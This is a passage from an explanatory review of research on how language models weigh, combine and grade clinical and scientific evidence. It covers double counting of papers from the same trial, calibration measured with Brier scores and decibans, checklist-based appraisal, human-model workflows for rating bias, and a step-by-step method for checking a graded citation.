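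The test is also more about plausibility than study quality, since the altered reports still described randomized trials. But the two are related, because a surprising result needs stronger evidence than an expected one. Mo and colleagues tried having another model flag implausible evidence, and having the model answer from memory before reading the trials. In the two small models they tested, both methods led to reasoning that took more account of the problem and to slightly more uncertain answers, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

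## Do models combine several studies correctly?

A model can weigh each study sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the studies overlap or because it combines them incorrectly. To measure these mistakes, researchers need to know how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

### How much should one study change a belief?

Bayes' rule answers this in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

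odds after the study = odds before the study × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the study's result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each study a weight:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor)

Researchers can measure the weight of evidence in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and I. J. Good introduced. Evidence worth ten decibans multiplies the odds by 10, and three decibans roughly double them. The weight equals the change in the log odds, so researchers can calculate it from the probabilities a model states before and after reading a study.

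Suppose a doctor thinks a drug is as likely to work as not, reads one trial, and is then 80% sure that it works. Her odds have risen from 1 to 4, which is 6 decibans. If an independent trial adds another 6 decibans, her odds rise to 16 and she is 94% sure. But if the second paper only reports more results from the first trial and she still gives it the full 6 decibans, she also ends up 94% sure, even though nobody has run a new study.

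How strongly a reader should believe a claim also depends on how plausible it was before the evidence came in. Six decibans of evidence raise a one-in-a-million belief to about four in a million, so a single trial of mustard gas as a medicine, like those Mo and colleagues constructed, should leave a reader almost as doubtful as before.

### Do models count the same trial twice?

One trial often produces several papers, such as a main report, a subgroup analysis and a long-term follow-up. In its handbook, Cochrane tells reviewers to link these papers and treat them as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models do the same.

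One of their cases concerns erenumab, a migraine drug. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. In the recognition task, the model sees both additions and picks the one that adds independent evidence. In the combining task, run as a separate call, it sees the main report and one addition, judges how well they support the claim, and marks whether there is "independent corroboration".

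GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 10 calls, but in the combining task it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent support in all 5 calls. Its scores were the same on two other claims, about asthma and kidney disease. Across nine claims, it handled the control cases, which added either an exact copy or nothing, correctly in all 45 calls.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The recognition prompt includes an explanation that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study is not independent, while the combining prompt has no definition of independence. GPT-5.5 may have treated support from a separate paper as "independent corroboration". In the kidney disease case, the error disappeared in all five calls when the researchers added a general rule about papers from the same trial.

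Krishna and colleagues then tested a fuller instruction on two new claims, about early HIV treatment and lung cancer. It told the model to group the papers by study before judging them, and that several reports from one study may add detail but don't count as separate support. The table shows how many calls wrongly counted the same-trial paper as independent:

| Model | HIV, without and with grouping | Lung cancer, without and with grouping |
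|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | No valid answers | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then no valid answers |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 still credited the truly independent trials in every call, so the instruction didn't just make it reluctant to credit anything. But the prompt also labeled each paper with the study it belonged to, which a model that finds papers by searching would have to work out for itself.

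The test covers just 14 clinical claims, and only five of them isolate this error. The others test whether a study applies to the claim, whether its result agrees with it, or several such questions at once. Repeating each call five times tests whether a model's answer is stable, not how common the error is. GPT-5.5 made the error at least once on each of the five claims, but the researchers selected those claims by hand. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of claims that trigger the error could be as low as 48%. The study therefore shows that a capable model can recognize that a paper reports the same trial and still count it as new support, but not how often this happens in ordinary answers. Because its main measure is a yes-or-no mark, the study also doesn't show how far such a paper would move the model's stated probability.

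### Should each source count only once?

A second paper from the same trial may still add something, such as evidence that the benefit lasted five years. How much it adds depends on how strongly its errors are correlated with those of the first paper. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this with puzzles that have exact answers.

In each puzzle, two sources give three reports each about a yes-or-no fact, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the reports from one source tend to be right or wrong together. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth, with the last two columns calculated from the researchers' figures:

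| Correlation between reports | Worth, in independent reports | Weight in decibans | Belief, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.65 |

Counting each source once is correct only in the last row, where the reports are copies. In the first row, it discards two-thirds of the evidence.

The researchers told four models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles. The average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Following the rule produces an error of almost exactly this size, so the two models must have been nearly perfect before they received it.

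GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction against double counting in only 165 of the 744 puzzles, yet its answers improved slightly, by 0.014. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The instruction can therefore make a good model worse, and how well a model follows it is a poor predictor of whether it helps.

These puzzles specify how reliable and how closely related the reports are, which medical papers don't. The results therefore show that the best models of late 2026 can do the arithmetic, but not whether they can estimate how much a follow-up paper adds. The grouping instruction in the study by Krishna and colleagues is safer than a strict count-once rule because it lets later papers contribute detail.

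Software that removes near-duplicates is unlikely to solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested a method that looks for duplicates by comparing the reports themselves. The method responded strongly to how the reports presented their content but barely to whether they came from the same evidence. A shared trial registration number is a much better clue. The two STRIVE papers have the same number, although their titles and reported results differ.

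### Does repetition persuade models?

Web searches make double counting easy, because dozens of pages may repeat one press release. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied the effect with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with about nine web passages each. On a sample of 200 questions, models read passages that all opposed their original answer. The passages were either distinct or rewordings of a single one. The table shows how often the models changed their answers:

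| Model | Distinct passages | Rewordings of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With only 200 questions, some of these gaps could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct passages did better when there were only one or two, but rewordings overtook them as the number of passages grew.

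Repetition may not fully explain the effect. An automatic check rated about three-quarters of GroupQA's passages as weak, so a set of distinct passages could dilute one good argument with several poor ones. The effect also shrank when the models started with one passage on each side. In that setting, distinct passages influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than rewordings did, but this was not consistent across the smaller models.

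Schuster and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their 13 downloadable models, using exact copies. A government agency gave one version of a fact and social media users gave another, each in a small table. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| What the model saw | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
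| One user, with the table printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users, named above a single copy of the table | 6 points |

The models responded much more to a second copy from the same user than to a second user, even though only the second user adds any new evidence. Repetition was enough to reverse their usual preference for the government source.

Prompting the models not to be influenced by simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice, and adding a prompt about credibility, worked better and cut the effect by up to 79%. All the models tested are now old and had to choose an answer without reasoning, so current models may resist repetition better.

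### Can models turn results into good probabilities?

MedEvidence, the benchmark built from Cochrane reviews, tests reading, judging and combining studies together. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) introduced EDB-Bio, a benchmark that focuses on how models weigh and combine results. Each model receives a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell, and up to 16 short summaries of other experiments, some relevant and some not. The model then states the probability that a real experiment, whose result it can't see, supported the hypothesis. The hypotheses come from three fields (drug effects on cells, gene knockouts and genetic associations), and the experiments supported half of them.

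Like the replication competition, EDB-Bio uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, both slightly worse than that. But the models could often distinguish supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Given one of each, Opus 5 assigned the higher probability to the supported hypothesis about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%.

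A forecaster can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score. Suppose a model gives every supported hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and every unsupported one 0.1. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is (0.8² + 0.1²) / 2, or 0.325. The two models made a milder version of this mistake by giving probabilities that were generally too low.

The models' low probabilities may have been reasonable. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant and about 10% of the gene knockouts had the effect in question. The researchers had raised the share of supported hypotheses to half without telling the models so in the normal prompt. A forecaster who starts from 9% is 10 decibans below one who starts from 50%. Opus 5 did beat the constant guess on genetic associations, scoring 0.202, and that field's catalogue consists mainly of positive findings. However,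 telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the starting point probably isn't the only problem.

### Do models overreact to evidence?

Igoe and colleagues also checked whether each new result moved the stated probability by the right amount. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, a 6-deciban update should go with a 6-deciban change in the actual odds that the hypothesis has support. The researchers summarized this as a slope:

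slope = change in the actual odds / change in the model's stated odds (both in decibans)

A slope below 1 means the model overreacts. With a slope of 0.5, a model that moves from 0.50 to 0.80 should have moved only to 0.67. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a downloadable model answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less. The method somewhat exaggerates the problem because it treats random variation between runs in a model's stated probability as a response to the evidence.

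Models can overreact to single results and still learn little overall, because their jumps in the wrong direction partly cancel their jumps in the right direction. After all 16 results, Opus 5 had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans towards the truth, enough to raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.58.

Models may also discard too much of what they already had reason to believe. Bayes' rule adds the new evidence to the full starting log odds. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models arithmetic problems along with an answer proposed by a tool or user. The models kept only 20% to 65% of the weight of their original preferences. A model that is 90% sure starts with log odds of 9.5 decibans. If it keeps 40% of that, it has 3.8 decibans left, equivalent to being 71% sure, before adding the new evidence.

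In some logic problems, models also adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. These problems involved proposed answers rather than studies, but the gap resembles the one in GPT-5.5's handling of papers from the same trial.

### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The order in which a reader meets a fixed set of results shouldn't change the conclusion. To test this, Igoe and colleagues placed one persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. They also tested whether models add up conflicting evidence properly. For this, they paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects. Both columns are in decibans, and 0 is ideal:

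| Model | Extra effect of coming first | Error in adding conflicting results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |

The order of the evidence hardly affects the two leading models. Opus 5 gives slightly more weight to later evidence, but this shifts a belief near 0.50 by less than two percentage points. Order effects are much larger in some older or smaller models, such as those that Han and colleagues tested with pairs of web pages.

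GPT-5.6 Sol also combined the conflicting results almost perfectly, so it can consistently add up the weights it assigns, even though those weights are often too large. These tests used short, uniform summaries, and a model might be less consistent with full papers that differ in length and style.

### What does training improve?

The Brier score is useful for training as well as testing, because it rewards honesty. If a hypothesis has a true chance q of being supported and the model states p, the expected score is:

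q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. If the true chance is 70%, the expected loss is 0.42 for an answer of 0.7 but only 0.30 for an answer of 1, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

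Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 96,000 hypotheses and called the resulting models Ibis0. One version writes its probability as text and was trained with the Brier score. Another, the classifier, outputs a number directly and was trained with a different strictly proper scoring rule.

For EDB-Bio, the Brier score is approximately 0.25 plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones:

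| Model | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Separation credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3, before training | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Ibis0, answering in text | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

Training nearly eliminated the calibration penalty and at least doubled the separation credit. It also raised the slope for overreaction from 0.13 to 0.89 in the version that answers in text. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its slope was only 0.41, and it gave the most extra weight to whatever came first (1.01 decibans). So a model can have a good overall score without responding properly to each new result.

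More than half of the test hypotheses in genetics also appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing all such overlaps changed the average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorization explains little of the improvement.

To see whether the skill carries over to a new field, they trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. The table gives the Brier scores:

| Field left out | Before training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
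|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene knockouts | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

In unfamiliar fields, the classifier kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separation. Its probabilities were more sensible, but it was hardly any better at identifying which hypotheses were likely to be right. In two of the three fields, it still did worse than a constant guess of 0.5.

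Even the gain in calibration may not carry over to ordinary research. In the study, half the hypotheses in every field had support, which Igoe and colleagues acknowledge may be why calibration transferred. A model that has learned to center its forecasts on 50% would be far too optimistic in a field where only one hypothesis in ten is true.

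## What makes a model's grades more reliable?

The best-supported ways to make a model's grades more reliable are giving it specific questions and having a person settle any disagreements with the model. Longer prompts, repeated runs and hand-picked passages have helped less. Training a model for calibration and grouping papers by trial help with combining studies, but not with grading a single one.

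### Do checklists help?

Kataoka, So and colleagues (*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, 2025) had ten models judge whether ten systematic reviews reported everything on the PRISMA 2020 checklist, the standard for reporting such reviews. The models matched human ratings 45.2% of the time without the checklist and 78.7% to 79.7% of the time with it, whether it was provided as plain text or in one of three structured formats.

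The gain looks large partly because the models scored so low without the checklist, when they had to recall its items from memory. The typical review in that collection reported about 34 of 53 items, so a program that marked every item as reported would have scored about 64%. With the checklist, the models scored about 15 points higher than that.

Even then, many models marked too many items as reported. In a larger run on 120 reviews, Qwen3-Max correctly identified 95.1% of the items that reviews had reported but only 49.3% of those they had left out. Human raters found no description of how the reviewers would tabulate or display results in 92 reviews, but Qwen3-Max passed all 92 on that item. GPT-5 was more balanced in the smaller test, correctly identifying 77.2% of reported items and 85.7% of omitted ones. Each review cost at most $0.60 and took at most five minutes. But PRISMA covers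 reporting, so these scores don't show that a model can tell strong evidence from weak.

The wording of the questions matters too. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with an expert on a checklist for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. One question was whether a paper gave the size of each group for every statistical model its researchers tried. The language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for just one statistical model. The team split that question in two, reworded others and dropped four.

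After the checklist was revised, Fleiss' kappa for all six raters rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on 38 papers about post-traumatic stress. It was about the same on two new topics. Some of the rise must come from dropping hard questions, including one that the models had answered correctly only about 10% of the time. GPT-5 mini's kappa with the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between their rankings of the papers by total score fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The other four models' rankings moved closer to the expert's. A team that edits a checklist to raise agreement should therefore check that it still separates good papers from poor ones.

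Simpler tools for rating trials may help in the same way. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (2026) found that three of four models reached at least moderate reliability with ROBUST-RCT, the proposed replacement for RoB 2. The paper credits how well the models followed the tool partly to its design.

### Where has more help failed?

In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in eight domains of bias. They gave the model the human reviewers' full written guidance and the passages those reviewers had picked out.

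GPT-5-mini gave the same rating as the reviewers' consensus 64.5% of the time. The two reviewers each matched that consensus 87.5% and 91.4% of the time, although they had helped to form it. Rating everything "low" would have matched it 92% of the time. Running the model five times and taking the most common answer left its agreement at 64%. The model was stricter than the consensus in about a third of its ratings, often because it treated a missing detail as a sign of bias, and more lenient in only 3%.

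The hand-picked passages may even have lowered GPT-5-mini's score, which rose to 74.4% when the model chose its own passages from the full paper. Huang, Tang and colleagues saw a smaller effect in one model, which was right 64.2% of the time when it searched a longer extract and 61.4% when it saw only the sentences that experts had marked. That result comes from a single run, so the gap could be noise. But a sentence that justifies a rating to an expert may leave out context that a model needs.

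*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) also found that more text helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score on RoB 2's factual questions was 0.60 with one retrieved paragraph and 0.71 with the whole paper. Adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning has had mixed results. In the benchmark by Huang, Tang and colleagues, it reduced how often DeepSeek V3.2 drew a wrong rating from the right sentences, from 26.2% to 24.4%, but slightly increased the rate for Qwen3 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. Kataoka and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 with four increasing limits on reasoning, and its accuracy was 79.0%, 82.9%, 76.1% and 80.5%, in that order. They used only five reviews, so these differences may be due to chance.

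A prompt can seem more accurate than it is if researchers choose it using the same data they test it on. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests from 229 studies. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report setting the test data aside before they tuned their prompts. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 79% by luck, so a team that reports only that score will overstate the prompt's accuracy by about nine points.

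Kataoka and colleagues were more careful, tuning their settings on five reviews and comparing the formats on ten others. They then tested the checklist on ten reviews from another specialty, where the models' accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 83.0%.

### Should fixed rules set the grade?

Another approach is to let the model answer factual questions and have a program turn its answers into a grade. GRADErater, which the GRADE Working Group is developing, also works from fixed rules. Huang, Tang and colleagues measured the effect on RoB 2 by comparing each model's direct ratings with those that the rules produced from the model's own answers:

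| Model | Direct ratings that matched the experts | Ratings from rules that matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% |

The rules mostly helped models that were bad at drawing conclusions. They did not improve GPT-5.1's grades overall, because a loss in one domain canceled its gains in others. The rules add little work, since the program needs only the answers to RoB 2's 22 questions. A reader can also see which answer led to the grade.

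Rules don't correct a model's wrong answers, though, and they can turn cautious answers into too many high-risk ratings. Chintalapati and colleagues' tool, ROBoto2, applies RoB 2's rules to a model's answers, which people can edit. On 276 trials of treatments for children, GPT-3.5's unedited answers led to 101 ratings of high risk of bias. After people corrected the answers, there were 47.

### How should people and models divide the work?

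In 2024, *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* tested a simple division of labor. One person and one model rate every item separately. If they agree, the rating stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. The study used an earlier version of PRISMA, the original AMSTAR, and PRECIS-2, which rates how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. The table compares five models, alone and paired with the same person:

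| Tool | Person alone | Models alone | Items on which both agreed | Items deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 63–70% | 89–96% | 25–41% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 53–74% | 91–96% | 27–52% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 38–55% | 80–86% | 70–76% |

The first three columns of figures show accuracy against the consensus of two human raters. The person in the pair was one of those raters, which inflates the accuracy of both the person and the pair.

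A pair can score well just by deferring the hard items, so its score doesn't show whether the model's disagreements pointed to real mistakes. On PRISMA, the person made 338 errors in 3,024 ratings. Claude 2 disagreed with 35% of the ratings, including 251 of the 338 errors (74%). If the second person had settled every deferred item correctly, 97% of the final ratings would have been right. GPT-4 was much less useful. The ratings it agreed with were 89% correct, no better than the person's ratings as a whole, so checking its disagreements would have been hardly better for finding errors than checking ratings at random.

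Using several models instead of a person worked less well. When PRISMA ratings were accepted only if all nine runs of the five models agreed, 88% of the accepted ratings were right, but 74% of the items still went to people.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment directly with the leading models of 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from Adam and colleagues. In 85 of 1,007 ratings, GPT-5-mini and the two reviewers' consensus disagreed about whether the risk of bias was on the low or the high side. A subject expert reviewed these 85 and agreed with the reviewers on 40, with the model on 26, and chose a rating in between on 19. So the expert changed more than half of these ratings, although two experienced people had already agreed on them. The expert could see the model's reasons, which may have been persuasive even when wrong. Still, a model that grades poorly by itself can apparently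 be a useful second check.

The main drawback is the time people must spend. Zhou and Hu report that their two models took 19 and 52 seconds per article, while an experienced reviewer needs about 16 minutes to apply RoB 2 to one study. Deferring only a third of the items to a second person may not save two-thirds of that person's work, because they may have to read most of the paper to judge even one item.

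### What do lookups, visible passages and quality labels add?

Looking up a trial's registration should help most with grading selective reporting, which is hard to judge from the published paper. But the overall gain may be small. When Nyrhi and colleagues used the reviewers' ratings of selective reporting for trials with missing protocols, DeepSeek V3's overall kappa rose only from 0.12 to 0.19, and o3's didn't rise.

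Retraction lookups have a better record, judging by the drop in retracted papers cited by the search tool Consensus after it added retraction data. They also take little effort, and a retraction can matter more than anything else about a paper.

Showing the passage behind each judgment makes the judgment easier to check, but there is little evidence that it makes the final grade more accurate. ROBoto2 displays three paragraphs beside each answer. Reviewers replaced 42.4% of GPT-3.5's answers, so they were evidently not just accepting them. They said they used the time they saved to check the evidence, but nobody measured whether their ratings improved. The three paragraphs may also omit the key evidence. In a separate check, the paragraph that experts had marked was among the search method's top three results only 45.5% of the time, although other paragraphs may sometimes have contained the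 same information.

Search tools could also rank results by evidence quality, so that a model reads the strongest studies first. Whether this improves the final answers seems to be untested. BioLinkBERT, the small model trained on expert labels, judged papers by their titles and abstracts, accepting 77.3% of the rigorous ones and rejecting 69.9% of the others. If 20% of the papers on a topic are rigorous, that filter would raise their share to 39%, but it would also discard nearly a quarter of the rigorous papers. Some of those might be the only ones on a rare side effect, so it would be safer to rank the papers it rejects lower than to remove them.

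Some research products put quality labels beside their results, such as "randomized trial" or "highly cited". These describe a study's design and popularity, but a badly run trial can earn both. Companies appear to disclose little about testing. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) compared 15 other systems for reviewing literature. For Elicit, DistillerSR and EPPI-Reviewer, they list only the vendor's own documentation as evidence. For Rayyan and Covidence, they list evaluations of the tools, but no comparison of quality labels with expert ratings. They weren't looking specifically for such comparisons, so some may exist. A buyer should ask what each label is based on, which model assigned it, and how often it matched experts' ratings on papers not used to develop it.

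PARIS gives a whole collection of papers a quality score from 0 to 100, based on citation links, topics and how the search was run. In one test, changes to the collection raised the score from 74.6 to 81.9. But the score can easily mislead because it doesn't measure whether the studies' results are trustworthy, so a well-connected collection of badly run trials could score highly.

### How do errors accumulate?

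A graded citation is useful only if the source exists, supports the claim and has the right quality rating. Jeong found that 99.3% of the identifiers cited by three models led to a record, and that 84.1% of the real papers supported the claim at least partly. The SAGE study put GPT-5 Pro's accuracy on risk of bias at 83%. Multiplying the three gives the share of citations that would pass every check:

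0.993 × 0.841 × 0.83 = 0.69

About 69% would pass, so an answer with five such citations would have a 16% chance of getting all of them right (0.69⁵).

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and borrows its rates from different studies, models and tasks. The first assumption turns out to matter less. If the rating errors fell on the same citations as the other errors wherever possible, 83% would pass, and if they never did, 67% would. Other published rates change the answer much more:

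| Change to the calculation | Citations that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| Use Jeong's second judge, who found support for 89.4% | 74% |
| Count only full support, 37.4% | 31% |
| Use o3's 46% agreement with a panel on RoB 2 | 38% |

The 69% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real product, but it shows which improvements would help most. Making every source support its claim would raise the figure to 82%, and making every quality rating correct would raise it to 84%. Making every link work would raise it by less than one percentage point.

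### How to check one graded citation

1. Open the link and check that the title, authors and year match the citation.
2. Look for a retraction or correction on the journal's page or in the Retraction Watch database. If the source is a preprint, look for a reviewed version.
3. Find the passage or table that supports the claim. Compare the patients, the numbers and the strength of the wording. If nothing in the source supports the claim, the grade no longer matters.
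4. Work out whether the grade covers one trial result or all the evidence on an outcome. If the model has given a single paper a GRADE rating, look for the systematic review it came from.
5. Before reading the model's reasons, note how the researchers formed the groups, how many people they analyzed, how many dropped out, and whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received which treatment. For a trial, compare the main outcome with the one in its registration.
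6. Now read the model's reasons. If they match your notes and lead to the grade, accept it provisionally. If they don't, ask a second person or find a recent systematic review that rated the study, and treat the source as ungraded until then.
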